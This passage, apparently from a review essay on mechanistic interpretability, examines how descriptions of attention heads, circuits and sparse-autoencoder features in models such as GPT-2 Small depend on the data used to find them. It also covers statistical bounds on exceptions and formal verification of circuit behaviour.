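A negative result like this is convincing only if the tests can detect a real difference. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules, one requiring copying from the prompt and one requiring recall of a memorised pair. In six of these models, ablation had already confirmed that the first rule depended on attention heads and the second on neurons. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their connections, while circuits for different rules shared 21%. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the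 other.

They found that circuits also transferred well between frequency ranges on a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a noun, although in one of the five models the circuit did slightly but significantly better on the range it came from. Copying is also a favourable case for transfer, because the rule is the same for every word. A change from prose to Python might require a different computation.

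These tests track connections between components, so they can miss changes inside one. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports such a change in GPT-2 Small when the names in an indirect-object prompt switch order. One head used nearly the same signals for both orders. Head 9.9 acted as a name mover in both, but some of its signals pointed in partly opposite directions for the two orders. A low-dimensional summary of head 9.9 fitted to one order could therefore fail on the other, even though the label "name mover" is correct for both.

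## Whether sparse autoencoders remove the problem

Many of the failures so far come from using a head or a neuron as the unit of description. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) let researchers use features instead. If an SAE could undo superposition, each feature in its dictionary would have one meaning, and a researcher could describe a head by listing the features it writes. The list for a head that handles both indentation and repeated words would include features for both. The researcher wouldn't have to guess which kinds of text to try, because the SAE would already have learned its features from hundreds of millions of tokens.

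### What an SAE optimises

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, studies the standard objective in an idealised form. Given activation vectors x₁ to x_N, the aim is to choose a dictionary W, a constant vector b and a list of strengths zᵢ for each vector, so as to minimise

the average over i of [ ‖Wzᵢ + b − xᵢ‖² + 2λ × (the sum of the entries of zᵢ) ]

The strengths can't be negative. Each column of W is one feature's direction and has length 1. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second term penalises using many features, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

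The whole objective is an average over the collected vectors, so what an entry in the dictionary is worth depends on the data. Suppose a feature appears in a share p of the vectors, always with strength s, along a direction that nothing else uses. Leaving it out costs s² each time it appears. With an entry for it, the best strength to assign is s − λ (if s is larger than λ), and the cost falls to 2λs − λ². The entry therefore lowers the average by

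p(s² − 2λs + λ²) = p(s − λ)²

If λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 that appears in one vector in 1,000 is worth 0.00064. A feature of strength 3 that appears in one vector in 100,000 is worth 0.00008, so a dictionary with room for only one of them will learn the first. If the same model is run on a dataset where the stronger feature is a hundred times as common, that feature is worth 0.0078, and the dictionary will learn it instead.

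A dictionary entry for a feature that never occurs in the training data does not reduce the SAE's training loss. Two networks that differ only in how they respond to such a feature would therefore get the same SAE from the same training procedure.

### Ten features for every head

The estimate that at least 90% of GPT-2 Small's heads have several roles comes from Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. In each layer, they joined the outputs of the 12 heads into one vector of 768 numbers, 64 per head, and trained an SAE on these vectors using OpenWebText. Most of the dictionaries had 24,576 features. Each feature's direction also has 768 entries, so it divides into 12 slices, one for each head:

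head k's share of a feature = length of slice k / sum of the lengths of all 12 slices

For every head, an annotator read the ten features in which it had the largest share and judged whether they were related.

| The head's top ten features | Heads |
|---|---|
| All related | 14 |
| Related, with one or two exceptions | 8 |
| In two clear groups | 4 |
| More mixed than that | 118 |

The 90% figure counts every head outside the first row. If we also treat the 8 heads in the second row as having one job, it falls to 85%.

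Kissane and colleagues call their figure a lower bound because one unrelated feature is enough to show that a head has a second job, while a head whose top ten features are all related might have another job that appears only in lower-ranked features. This assumes that the unrelated features are real. In random samples, the researchers could interpret about 80% of features on average. If the annotator counted every uninterpretable feature as unrelated, a head with a single job would have ten related features only 11% of the time, which is close to the share the study found. But this kind of noise can't explain the result, because it would also give about 57% of heads one or two unrelated features, and only 8 of 144 heads had one or two.

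A more serious doubt is how broadly to define a head's job. All ten features of head 5.10 track what a passage is about and raise the probability of related words. The annotator classed the head as polysemantic because some of the topics were unrelated, but the researchers acknowledge that "context head" would be a plausible single label. A more lenient annotator could have classed noticeably fewer heads as polysemantic.

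The researchers checked one head without using the SAE. The top features of head 10.2 suggested that it copies digits, as in a series of numbered images, and completes web addresses. They wrote prompts for each task and ablated each head in layer 10. Removing head 10.2 hurt performance the most on both tasks. This is good evidence for that head, but they did not run the same test on the other heads classed as polysemantic. It seems safe to say that most heads in GPT-2 Small write several kinds of feature, but the exact number is less certain. The count of polysemantic heads also doesn't mean that those heads are unintelligible, although He and colleagues cite it as if it did.

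### What the dictionary helped to find

The lists were at least as useful for suggesting experiments. GPT-2 Small has two induction heads in layer 5, and nobody knew why it had both. Many of the top features of head 5.1 responded only when at least two tokens in a row had occurred before, while those of head 5.5 usually required only one repeated token.

Kissane and colleagues tested heads 5.1 and 5.5 on random repeated tokens. When only one token matched, head 5.1 gave less than 30% of its attention to the token that induction would predict, while head 5.5 gave it about 70%. With longer matches, head 5.1's share rose to over 70%. They then took real text with longer matches and replaced the earlier of two matching tokens, so that only one still matched. Head 5.1's attention to the predicted token fell from 55% to 5%, while head 5.5's was still 43%. A test that used only long repeated passages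 would have made the two heads look alike.

The SAEs also revealed a detail that the indirect-object prompts had hidden. Wang and colleagues had found that some heads pass on information about the position of the repeated name, but hadn't worked out what that information was. On ordinary text, the features that carried this information responded to repeated words that had earlier appeared just before or just after "and". The usual prompts join the two names with "and", so they can't be used to distinguish "the second name" from "the name after 'and'".

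To separate the two, the researchers replaced the outputs of the attention layers responsible with outputs from altered prompts. When they changed all the names and added text in two places, the model kept 93% of its preference for the right name, relative to a baseline with those outputs removed. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept 43%. The SAE's training on much more varied text than the prompts made the difference.

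Even these features don't have a single meaning at every activation strength. In a two-layer model, one feature responds within questions that start with "Which". Its strong activations fit that description well, but its weak ones also occur on a mixture of other text. A similar feature, which predicts "board" when that token followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, was also mixed when weak. Kissane and colleagues suggest that their rule for identifying matching text was too crude, that interference adds some activity, and that the dictionary was too small. It had about 16,000 entries for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, so features without their own entry may appear as weak activity in several others. Someone who labels SAE features from their top-activating examples will miss the other text that activates them weakly, just as with neurons.

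### One model, two dictionaries

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024), Kissane and other researchers trained two SAEs on the same layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. One was trained on the Pile and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Each had 32,768 features and used 400 million tokens of training data. The researchers measured how much of the variation in the model's activations each SAE could reproduce.

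| SAE's training data | Tested on chat | Tested on the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| The Pile | 75.4% | 80.8% |

An SAE's training data can matter more than a loss of six or seven percentage points on unfamiliar data suggests. The researchers examined a direction that earlier work had linked to refusing harmful requests. They computed it by averaging the model's activations at the end of harmful instructions and subtracting the average for harmless ones. It took more than 32 features from the Pile SAE to approximate this direction better than a single feature from the chat SAE.

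The chat SAE's two most important features for this direction responded at the end of harmful requests. The Pile SAE's top two responded mainly at the end of the assistant's replies and at line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The Pile SAE did have a coarser feature for text that refers to harm. According to the researchers, such text is fairly common on the web, while harmful requests are rare, so a feature for those requests would add little to a dictionary of limited size.

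The training data mattered more than the model. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on chat data reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile.

The study covers one small model and has only one SAE for each combination of model and data, even though SAEs also vary by chance. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B from different random starting points, had only 30% of their features in common. The small-model study's gap of 32 features to one is probably too large to be chance, especially as the researchers had a good explanation for it, but they didn't repeat the training to check.

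More data would make separate SAE runs more consistent, though the usual scores may not show when there is enough. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that good performance doesn't guarantee that a second run will find the same features, and that the match between runs keeps improving substantially with more data. Two researchers could therefore describe the same head with different lists of features, even if both used SAEs that reconstruct its outputs well.

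### New text and new combinations

Dorrell derived conditions that the features of any optimal dictionary must satisfy. Real SAEs met these conditions on their training data, but increasingly failed to meet them as the test data became less similar to the training data.

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, propose a geometric reason for such failures. Activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions, and different text changes which ones. A dictionary fitted to the old directions then captures less of the new activations. If Π_new projects a vector onto the main directions in the new text and Π_dict projects it onto the main directions of the dictionary, the mismatch is

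gap = ‖Π_new − Π_dict‖

The avoidable error in projecting the new activations onto the dictionary's main directions is provably between two constant multiples of the square of this gap. Low-dimensional summaries of queries and keys had much the same problem.

The repair rotates the dictionary towards the new directions and then refits it, using about 2,000 activations from the new text. On prompts designed to make models hallucinate, replacing GPT-2 Small's activations with the SAE's reconstructions changed the model's loss by 0.041 before the repair and by 0.002 after it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the repair reduced the change only from 0.065 to 0.060.

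Misaligned directions are only part of the problem. In a test with transcoders, related dictionaries that predict a layer's output from its input, rotation alone closed the gap completely. But it reduced the effect of removing the most important features from 0.74 to 0.44 on the researchers' scale, where higher is better. The full repair raised that effect to 0.96.

The repair also doesn't change the part of the SAE that decides which features are active, and it can't add an entry for something the original data lacked. Lim and colleagues warn that because the repair changes the features' directions, it may also change the features' meanings and effects, so someone would have to check the old labels again.

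Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can fail on new combinations of features even when each feature appeared in training. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes artificial data in which feature 1 occurs with feature 2, and feature 2 with feature 3, but features 1 and 3 occur together only in the test data. With more features than dimensions, SAEs failed to recover the original features. Sparse coding, which searches for the best combination of features separately for each input, recovered them.

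Any such search has limits. In the toy model's pentagon, features 1 and 3 together produce exactly the same vector as feature 2 at a strength of 0.618. A sparsity penalty favours the one-feature explanation, which is the right guess when features rarely occur together but will usually be wrong on a dataset full of inputs that contain both 1 and 3. Exact coincidences like this should be much rarer in spaces with hundreds of dimensions.

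If SAE features kept one meaning everywhere, classifiers built from them should work fairly well on unfamiliar text. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested this on eight datasets, with changes such as translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Simple classifiers generally did better with the model's raw activations than with SAE features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* likewise found that SAE features used to detect answerable questions in Gemma 2 models transferred inconsistently to new domains. These results are somewhat indirect, because a classifier can fail if the SAE loses useful information, even if its features keep their meanings.

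### One job, hundreds of entries

An attention-output SAE describes what a layer writes but not why its heads attend where they do. Lorsa, by He and colleagues, learns attention patterns as well. Each of its simple heads reads along a single direction v and writes along a single direction o:

output(i) = [ the sum over j of weight(i, j) × (v · xⱼ) ] × o

In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 of these heads replace the 12 in each layer, and only the 64 with the largest activations contribute to the output at a given token. Groups of 64 heads share the same queries and keys, because giving each head its own small QK circuit made the results much worse. Training minimises the difference between Lorsa's output and the original layer's, again averaged over a dataset. For Pythia, the text came in pieces of 256 tokens, so Lorsa could not learn from it any behaviour that requires looking back 300 tokens.

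Lorsa heads were about as easy for GPT-4o to describe as SAE features. In 24 comparisons, Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6 and lower in 3. Some heads respond to specific properties of the input. When Llama-3.1-8B computes 36 + 62, one head responds to a first number between 27 and 43, another to a first number ending in 4 to 6, and a third to a first number ending in 6 to 8, so 36 is the only number that fits all three.

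Descriptions of these heads can still depend on the task. One head has no clear relation to the numbers in addition or subtraction, but in multiplication it responds when the second number is 3, 6, 30 or 60. Another responds in addition when the second number ends in 4, and on ordinary text it activated most strongly on a team's 4-4-2 formation. Someone who tested the heads only on addition would have little to say about the first and would probably describe the second too narrowly, much as Olah did in his early work on arithmetic.

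Luger and colleagues object to having each unit write in only one direction, as both Lorsa and attention-output SAEs do. A head that copies whatever it attends to has to write a different vector for each word, so these methods split that one behaviour into many features. They do the same to successor heads.

In the two-layer model, for example, Kissane and colleagues found 586 features that depended mainly on a single induction head. In an automatic test, 450 of them behaved like induction for one particular token, compared with 3 of 500 features from a control group. The short description "It copies what followed last time" covers all of this behavior.

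The sparsity objective also encourages splitting. Dorrell shows that an optimal dictionary never contains a feature that is active only when another one is, so it can't have an entry for induction in general alongside one for induction of "board". Larger dictionaries also tend to divide features further. One SAE had a single feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, while a larger one had separate features for its digits and letters. The number of entries on a head's list therefore depends partly on dictionary size, which makes it a poor measure of how many jobs the head does.

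A long list is also worse than a rule at predicting what happens on new inputs. If a rare word never appeared in the SAE's training data, the list will have no entry for copying it, although the head may still copy it. The list is what Olah calls an on-distribution story, rather than a global one like the rule. But a list can reveal exceptions that a rule hides, such as the function words that L10H7 doesn't suppress.

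Luger and colleagues would expect a good decomposition to keep their answer-selection head as one unit that writes in many directions. Neither Lorsa nor an attention-output SAE can do this.

### Checking the dictionary

SAEs solve a substantial part of the original problem. They can separate jobs that a single head or neuron mixes together, and a dictionary trained on web text covers far more than any prompt template. But a similar problem remains. Just as a direct description of a head depends on the inputs a researcher used to observe it, a description from an SAE depends on which inputs the SAE learned from, how many entries its dictionary had, and which examples someone used to label those entries.

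An SAE has one advantage over a written description, which is that anyone can measure its reconstruction error on new text without labelling anything. A sudden rise in that error is a good reason to distrust the dictionary on that text. But the error depends mostly on whatever is common and strong in the activations. For example, the Pile SAE still captured 75% of the variation on chat data while largely missing refusal.

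L10H7 may be another example. Kissane and colleagues found SAE features for copy suppression in its layer and traced them mainly to this head. But when they replaced the outputs of the last few attention layers with SAE reconstructions, the model's preference for the right name increased on the indirect-object task. They suspected that the SAEs lacked the features that L10H7 and L11H10 use to suppress particular names, perhaps because any one name is rare in OpenWebText. They didn't investigate further. If they were right, a list of L10H7's features learned from broad data would omit the behaviour researchers first noticed on a narrow task.

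## What evidence supports each wider claim

People often use the same short description, such as "this is a copy suppression head", for claims that cover very different numbers of inputs. The four claims below are ordered from weakest to strongest, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim about a component | Evidence that supports it | Closest case so far |
|---|---|---|
| It does X on these prompts | Ablation and controls on fresh prompts of the same kind | L10H7 lowers the right name's logit |
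| X is its main role on the training distribution | A random sample of training text, weighted by the component's effect | L10H7 suppresses copied tokens |
| It does nothing else there | A very large independent sample, which can only limit how common exceptions are | None |
| It does X on all inputs | An exhaustive test or a proof | The two heads in the four-string example |

### Claims about one set of prompts

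Even the narrowest claim can run several things together. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separates four kinds of evidence that a head performs some operation:

- **Necessity:** removing the head damages the behaviour.
- **Decodability:** a simple classifier can read the task from the head's activation.
- **Same-prompt repair:** after an ablation, putting the head's original activation back undoes the damage.
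- **Cross-prompt transfer:** moving the activation into a different prompt makes the model perform the first prompt's operation there.

Quirke looked for such heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using short questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. He zeroed heads one at a time and kept those whose removal hurt performance on one kind of question more than on the others.

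In Qwen2.5-7B, removing a set of five heads mainly hurt performance on questions about the time some hours before or after a given time. The log-probability of the right answer to these questions fell by 1.875 nats, which divides its probability by about 6.5. The largest drop on any other kind of question was 0.486 nats, a factor of about 1.6. Restoring the activation of the leading head, L0H0, in the second half of the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from ablating that head, while restoring it where the model answers repaired only 6%. A classifier could also extract task information from the five heads, so L0H0 seemed to carry the requested operation.

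Quirke then took L0H0's activation from a question about adding hours and put it into a matched question about subtracting them. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209 nats, so its probability more than tripled. But in the control, an activation from a question with the same operation as the target raised the corresponding score by even more, 1.338. Scores for impossible and badly formatted answers also rose, so the head had carried over something general about the other prompt rather than the instruction to add.

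Quirke ran the transfer test on eight other heads or sets of heads whose damage he could repair at the prompt, and all eight also failed.

These failures don't show that the heads play no part in choosing the operation. The rest of the target prompt still specifies subtraction, and other heads may carry that information, so one head's activation might be too weak to override them. A positive control supports this possibility. When Quirke changed Qwen's activations by adding a direction known to specify a task, success rose from 27% to 80% on prompts that left the task open, but the direction had no effect when the prompt explicitly specified the opposite task. He ran the full transfer test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, with 25 questions of each type in fixed templates and no confidence intervals for the transfer figures. He therefore concludes only that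 the first three kinds of evidence don't establish a transferable operation in these models, not that none exists.

So "L0H0 matters for time arithmetic on these prompts" is well supported, and "L0H0 selects addition" is not, although both concern the same prompts.

The choice of measurement can matter as much as the choice of test. Five heads in Qwen looked specific to arithmetic because removing them raised the loss by 0.364 nats on arithmetic and by at most 0.051 on anything else. Quirke then counted how often removing the heads made the exact answer wrong. This happened on 9.2% of 120 arithmetic questions, but the rate on control questions reached 10%, mostly because of the time questions.

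Barez and colleagues propose a specificity score that divides an intervention's effect on the target behaviour by the sum of its effects on that behaviour and a set of control behaviours. The score depends on which controls are used. Quirke's controls were other short questions, so they could not reveal a function that these heads have only in French prose or Python code.

### Prompts that vary two things at once

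A description can also be wrong about the prompts that produced it. In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) searched GPT-2 Small for heads that detect whether a token has appeared before. He wrote 100 sets of matched sentences in which a word such as "doctor" either appeared twice or was replaced by a new word. Head L3H0 put 27.7% of its attention on the first occurrence when the word was repeated, and about 0.5% on a random earlier position when the word was new. Balogh reports a ratio of 51, the fourth highest among the model's 144 heads. The fifth highest was 2.7.

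He suspected that the top four heads work like Bloom filters. A Bloom filter is a compact data structure for recording which items a program has seen. It never misses a stored item, but it gives more false alarms as it fills up. L3H0 appeared to fit this closely, since its false alarms rose almost exactly along the theoretical curve as the number of different tokens in the text increased.

However, the texts with more distinct tokens were also longer, so Balogh repeated the experiment with every sequence padded to 200 tokens and varied only the number of distinct tokens.

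| Different tokens | L3H0 | L1H11 | L0H1 | L0H5 | Control heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 62.7% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 20 | 100% | 97.3% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 180 | 100% | 100% | 4.0% | 0.7% | 100% |

The percentages are false alarm rates on tokens that had not appeared before. L3H0 gave a false alarm every time, as did heads with no suspected role in detecting repeats, so its earlier curve had come from the length of the text. Balogh reclassified L3H0 as a head that attends to earlier text in general.

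The new label doesn't explain everything either, because a head that attended equally to all earlier text would not give a repeated word 51 times as much attention as a random earlier position. The false-alarm test seems to have counted a false alarm whenever a new token's total attention to earlier tokens exceeded 10%, so a head could fail the test and still favour repeats when they occur. The experiment disproves the Bloom filter account of L3H0 but doesn't explain the result on the matched sentences.

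Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, planned for a similar confound. They looked for heads that help a model tell a "marinated lamb" from a "friendly lamb" by attending from "lamb" to the word before it. Any previous-token head would do that too, so they subtracted each head's usual attention to the previous token, inserted "kind of" between the two words, and rewrote the sentences so that a verb gave the clue. The heads in a 14-million-parameter Pythia model were not very robust to these changes, while several in a 410-million-parameter model were robust. Ablating the chosen heads impaired performance particularly in the smaller model, so a large ablation effect did not show that a head's behaviour would carry over to differently built sentences.

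### The main role on ordinary text

To claim that X is a component's main role on the training distribution, a researcher needs a random sample from that distribution, but the sample can be small. Suppose 70 of 100 randomly chosen activations fit the description. The true share is between about 61% and 79%, with 95% confidence, so the description covers most of the component's activations.

A description that fits most of the sampled examples may still miss most of what the component contributes, because a few strong activations can matter more than many weak ones. The researcher can correct for this by sampling examples in proportion to the component's effect on the model's predictions, so that an example with twice the effect is twice as likely to be picked. The share of sampled examples that fit the description then estimates how much of the component's total effect the description covers.

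L10H7 meets this standard better than any other head, because copy suppression alone reproduced 76.9% of its direct effect on the model's predictions for ordinary web text. Olah's early account of arithmetic failed the standard because he had looked only at arithmetic. Nobody can yet apply the standard to the answer-selection head in Claude Haiku 3.5, because its description, "finds relevant content", is too vague to check.

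A researcher who tries many labels and keeps the best one also has to allow for luck. The formulas from Yan and colleagues correct for this by widening the margin of error. For the 164,246 Quora questions, the margin grows from 0.34 to 0.57 percentage points if the researcher picks the best of 1,000 labels.

Rare features are a bigger problem. Suppose the researcher wants to know what share of the inputs that fit the label actually activate the neuron. Only those inputs count towards the sample, and with k of them the formula gives

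margin of error = √(ln(2/0.05) / 2k)

If the feature occurs in one input in 1,000, a random sample of 10,000 inputs contains about 10 examples, and the margin of error is 43 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 740 examples, or 740,000 random inputs. A researcher who knows which feature to look for can avoid most of this sampling by searching for examples directly, but can't do so for a function they haven't thought of.

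### How many examples would reveal a second function

A sample can never show that a component does nothing else, but it can limit how common the exceptions are. If a fraction p of inputs are exceptions, the chance that n independent samples contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a researcher examines n independent samples and finds no exception, they can say with 95% confidence that the exception rate is below about 3/n. The limit is 1% for 300 samples and 0.06% for 5,000. Even the lower limit allows 600,000 exceptions in a billion tokens. By the same formula, a researcher needs about 3 million samples for a 95% chance of seeing a feature that occurs once in a million.

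Finding no effect in a small sample doesn't rule one out. Quirke looked for a direction in Qwen that would switch the inner operation in problems such as (a + b) × c. None of 32 trials produced the other operation's answer, which puts the upper limit on the success rate at 10.9%, so the switch could still work as often as about one time in nine. (With no successes in n trials, his method gives a limit of about 3.7/n.)

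The formula holds only if the researcher recognises every exception. If they miss half, the limit doubles to 6/n. This is another reason to prefer precise descriptions, which a program can check. One person checking 3 million examples at ten seconds each would need more than 8,000 hours. Finding exactly one exception needn't end the exercise, because it raises the limit only to about 4.7/n.

The limit applies only to the kind of example the researcher sampled. If all 300 examples come from a neuron's strongest activations, the 1% limit doesn't cover weaker ones. A purely random sample includes activations of any strength, but may contain few of them. If the neuron is active on 1% of tokens, then 5,000 random tokens include only about 50 activations, and exceptions could make up as much as 6% of all activations.

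It is better to divide the activations into bands by strength and sample each band. If there are ten bands and 300 examples from each contain no exceptions, the upper limit on the exception rate in any single band is 1%, with 95% confidence. For all ten limits to hold at once with 95% confidence, each must rise to about 1.8%. The weakest bands usually matter least for the model's predictions, but a second function is most likely to go unnoticed there.

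**Tokens from the same text.** Two tokens from one document are much more alike than two from different documents. If a head does something unusual in Welsh, it may do so at every token of a Welsh document and nowhere else, so reading more tokens from the same English documents won't help. Survey researchers have a standard correction for this kind of clustering:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

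Here m is the number of tokens taken from each document, and ρ measures how alike tokens from the same document are, where 0 means no more alike than usual and 1 means identical.

The study that followed up head 1.4 had about 5 million rows of attention from 5,000 prompts, or 1,000 rows per prompt. Those rows would be equivalent to about 50,000 independent ones if ρ were 0.1, and to 5,000 if ρ were 1. The upper limit on how often an unseen behaviour occurs could be anywhere from 0.00006% to 0.06%, depending on how strongly the behaviour clusters within prompts. Nobody can measure ρ for a behaviour they have never seen, so the safe choice is to count documents. Taking one token from each of many documents also solves the problem.

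**A change of distribution.** The overall exception rate is an average over different kinds of text:

overall rate = the sum over kinds of (share of that kind × exception rate within it)

Suppose that a description has no exceptions in 5,000 random documents, so its overall exception rate is below 0.06%. If git diffs make up 0.05% of documents, the description could still be wrong about every one of them. This is plausible, since the line-counting heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 did behave differently in git diffs. In a tool that reads only git diffs, the description could then fail every time.

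If the distribution changes but no kind of text becomes more than ten times as common, the exception rate can rise at most tenfold, here to 0.6%. The sample gives no limit on the exception rate for text that the original distribution didn't contain.

None of the heads described so far has passed a test of this kind, so the claim that a head does nothing else on the training distribution remains unproved for all of them. Researchers studying the line-width head in Claude Haiku 3.5 saw few examples outside its three known functions, but they didn't report a count from a random sample.

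### All inputs

Sampling cannot establish a claim about every possible input, because any untested input could be an exception. If there are few enough inputs, a researcher can test them all. This is possible for the four-string example, and researchers did it for every year from 1000 to 1999 in one fixed prompt and found that a head responded only up to 1986. But GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and accepts up to 1,024 at once, so it has about 10^4814 possible full-length inputs.

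Reading the weights partly avoids this problem. The weight tests of L10H7 covered every token in the vocabulary, including tokens too rare to appear in any reasonable sample. But they depend on the head receiving vectors like those in the calculation, whereas real vectors also contain whatever earlier layers have added.

One could try to drop this assumption by allowing every vector that the architecture permits. GPT-2 normalises each vector before a head reads it, so that its 768 squared entries add up to 768 (leaving aside some learned scaling that one can fold into the weights). Suppose that W_QK can stretch a vector by a factor of at most 1. Then for any text whatsoever,

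|score(i, j)| ≤ 768 × 1 / √64 = 96

The limit of −96 to 96 on attention scores holds for all inputs, but it is almost useless because scores in that range permit practically any attention pattern. To get a tighter limit, a researcher has to know which vectors can occur together, and that requires understanding the earlier layers.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied toy models with a single layer of attention, so there were no earlier layers to explain. The models were trained to output the largest of several numbers, and the researchers proved lower limits on their accuracy. As *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) summarises the method, a researcher turns an explanation into a program that reads the weights and returns a worst-case limit on performance. A more faithful explanation gives a tighter limit or a shorter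 proof, so the proof's limit and length also indicate how good the explanation is. The main obstacle was that small errors with no apparent structure accumulated, and larger models have many more of them. A proof has to assume that these errors all push in the worst direction at once, even if they mostly cancel in practice.

### Searching for exceptions on purpose

A researcher can also search for inputs that break a description. They start with an ordinary text and repeatedly make the change that moves the component furthest from its described behaviour. This can find combinations that would almost never occur in a random sample, and a single exception refutes a claim about all inputs. But a search that finds no exceptions doesn't prove the claim. It also doesn't put a limit like 3/n on the rate of exceptions, because its inputs aren't a random sample.

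Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, set this out in terms of limits from two sides. Let δ* be the largest error that a description makes anywhere in some set of inputs. Then

largest error found by searching ≤ δ* ≤ limit proved by a verifier

A verifier is a program that calculates an upper limit on a network's output for a whole set of inputs at once. This limit is usually too high because the calculation is cautious, while the search's result is usually too low. If the two are close, the researcher knows the worst case quite precisely.

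Ladner and Althoff applied this to sparse autoencoders and transcoders in five families of models. They searched for changes to a sentence that most altered its 20 strongest features. When they replaced one word with a synonym, the worst cases they found kept on average 11 to 18 of the 20, depending on the model and the type of dictionary. When a language model rephrased whole sentences, the sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 kept only about 5.

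The dictionary's features may change because the model itself is responding to the new word. GPT-2's next-token prediction changed for 21% of the single-word replacements. Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured the difference between the dictionary's output and the model's. Both the error found by searching and the proved limit were higher in GPT-2's later layers, so the increase was not just a result of the verifier overestimating the error. Retraining one sparse autoencoder with the verifier in the loop lowered the proved limit by about 90%, but they could still prove survival for only two or three of its top 20 features.

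These proofs cover one layer at a time because the verifiers can't yet follow a set of sentences through the whole model. At each layer, the researchers used the smallest convex region containing the activations from their altered sentences. A sentence they hadn't tried could produce activations outside that region.

### Proofs over a region of inputs

Several groups have recently proved that a circuit or an attention pattern holds throughout some region. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for circuits in small image classifiers. They fed the same input to the full network and to the circuit, and had a verifier check that

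|circuit(z) − network(z)| ≤ δ for every z within a distance ε of a chosen image

An ordinary search finds circuits by testing them on sample images. On four image datasets, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits found this way stayed within the tolerance throughout the region, although they had matched the network on the samples. All the circuits with proofs did, by design, and they were only slightly larger. For handwritten digits, they averaged about 16 neurons, compared with about 13 for the ordinary circuits. Finding a circuit with a proof took about ten minutes, while the ordinary search took a third of a second.

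Hadad and colleagues found a similar weakness in the values that researchers substitute for removed parts. They took circuits that matched the network when the removed parts were set to zero or to an average, then let those values vary over the range that nearby inputs could produce. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits still matched.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved limits for attention heads in GPT-2 Small. Their method relies on the fact that attention weights add up to one. Suppose that within some region, a head's attention to three tokens stays in these ranges:

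| Token | Lowest attention | Highest attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Token 1 always gets the most attention, even though the ranges for tokens 1 and 2 both include 0.5. Token 3 always gets at least 0.2, so the other two share at most 0.8. Token 1 gets at least 0.5, which leaves at most 0.3 for token 2.

The researchers applied this to heads 0.1 and 0.10, which Wang and colleagues had both labelled as detectors of repeated tokens. They used 60 prompts with a repeated name and let every entry of the tokens' vectors vary by up to 0.0005. For head 0.10, they could prove that the most-attended token stayed the same in all 60 prompts. For head 0.1, they could do so in only one, or 1.7%. A failed proof doesn't show that the attention really changes, since the limits may simply be too loose. But head 0.1 had also been less consistent on the unaltered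 prompts, where it attended to the earlier copy of the name in 36 of 60 cases, against 60 of 60 for head 0.10. (Head 0.1 is the same head as L0H1, one of the two most precise detectors of repeats in Balogh's experiment, so the answer seems to depend on the test.)

The regions are extremely small, since a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest vector for a different token. Such a region contains only the original prompt, so the proof doesn't cover even the same sentence with one name changed. The proof can help to compare two heads, but it doesn't extend a description to new prompts. Zhang and colleagues also tried a much wider region, spanning five paraphrases of a sentence, but only in a tiny version of BERT.

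A head with a stable attention pattern isn't always important. In a toy model with two heads, Zhang and colleagues found that the head with the more stable pattern was mostly idle. The useful head had to change its attention when the input changed.

### A proof for 1,280 prompts

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, chose a region made of actual text. He listed 1,280 prompts that end inside a quotation and proved that a circuit in a model the size of GPT-2 Small always chooses the right closing mark, single or double. Running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts would establish that much. A solver, a program that checks logical and arithmetical statements, also proved that the answer survives small changes to the model's final vector. If the right mark's logit leads by a margin M, and u and v are the output directions for the right and wrong marks, then the answer stays the same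 as long as no entry of the final vector changes by more than

M / (the sum over entries i of |uᵢ − vᵢ|)

For example, with a lead of 2 and a sum of 100, each entry could change by just under 0.02. The smallest value across the 1,280 prompts was about 0.015.

The circuit has only three connections, but Somani had to build much of it. He removed the model's normalisation steps, replaced attention heads with short programs and adjusted how the model reads those programs' outputs. The proof is about the rebuilt model, as he acknowledges. When he tried to extract circuits from existing models, small circuits came close but made mistakes on prompts he hadn't used to find them. For a nearly identical task with brackets, the only exact circuit kept all 144 heads. He also published a prompt, outside the list, on which the quotation circuit fails.

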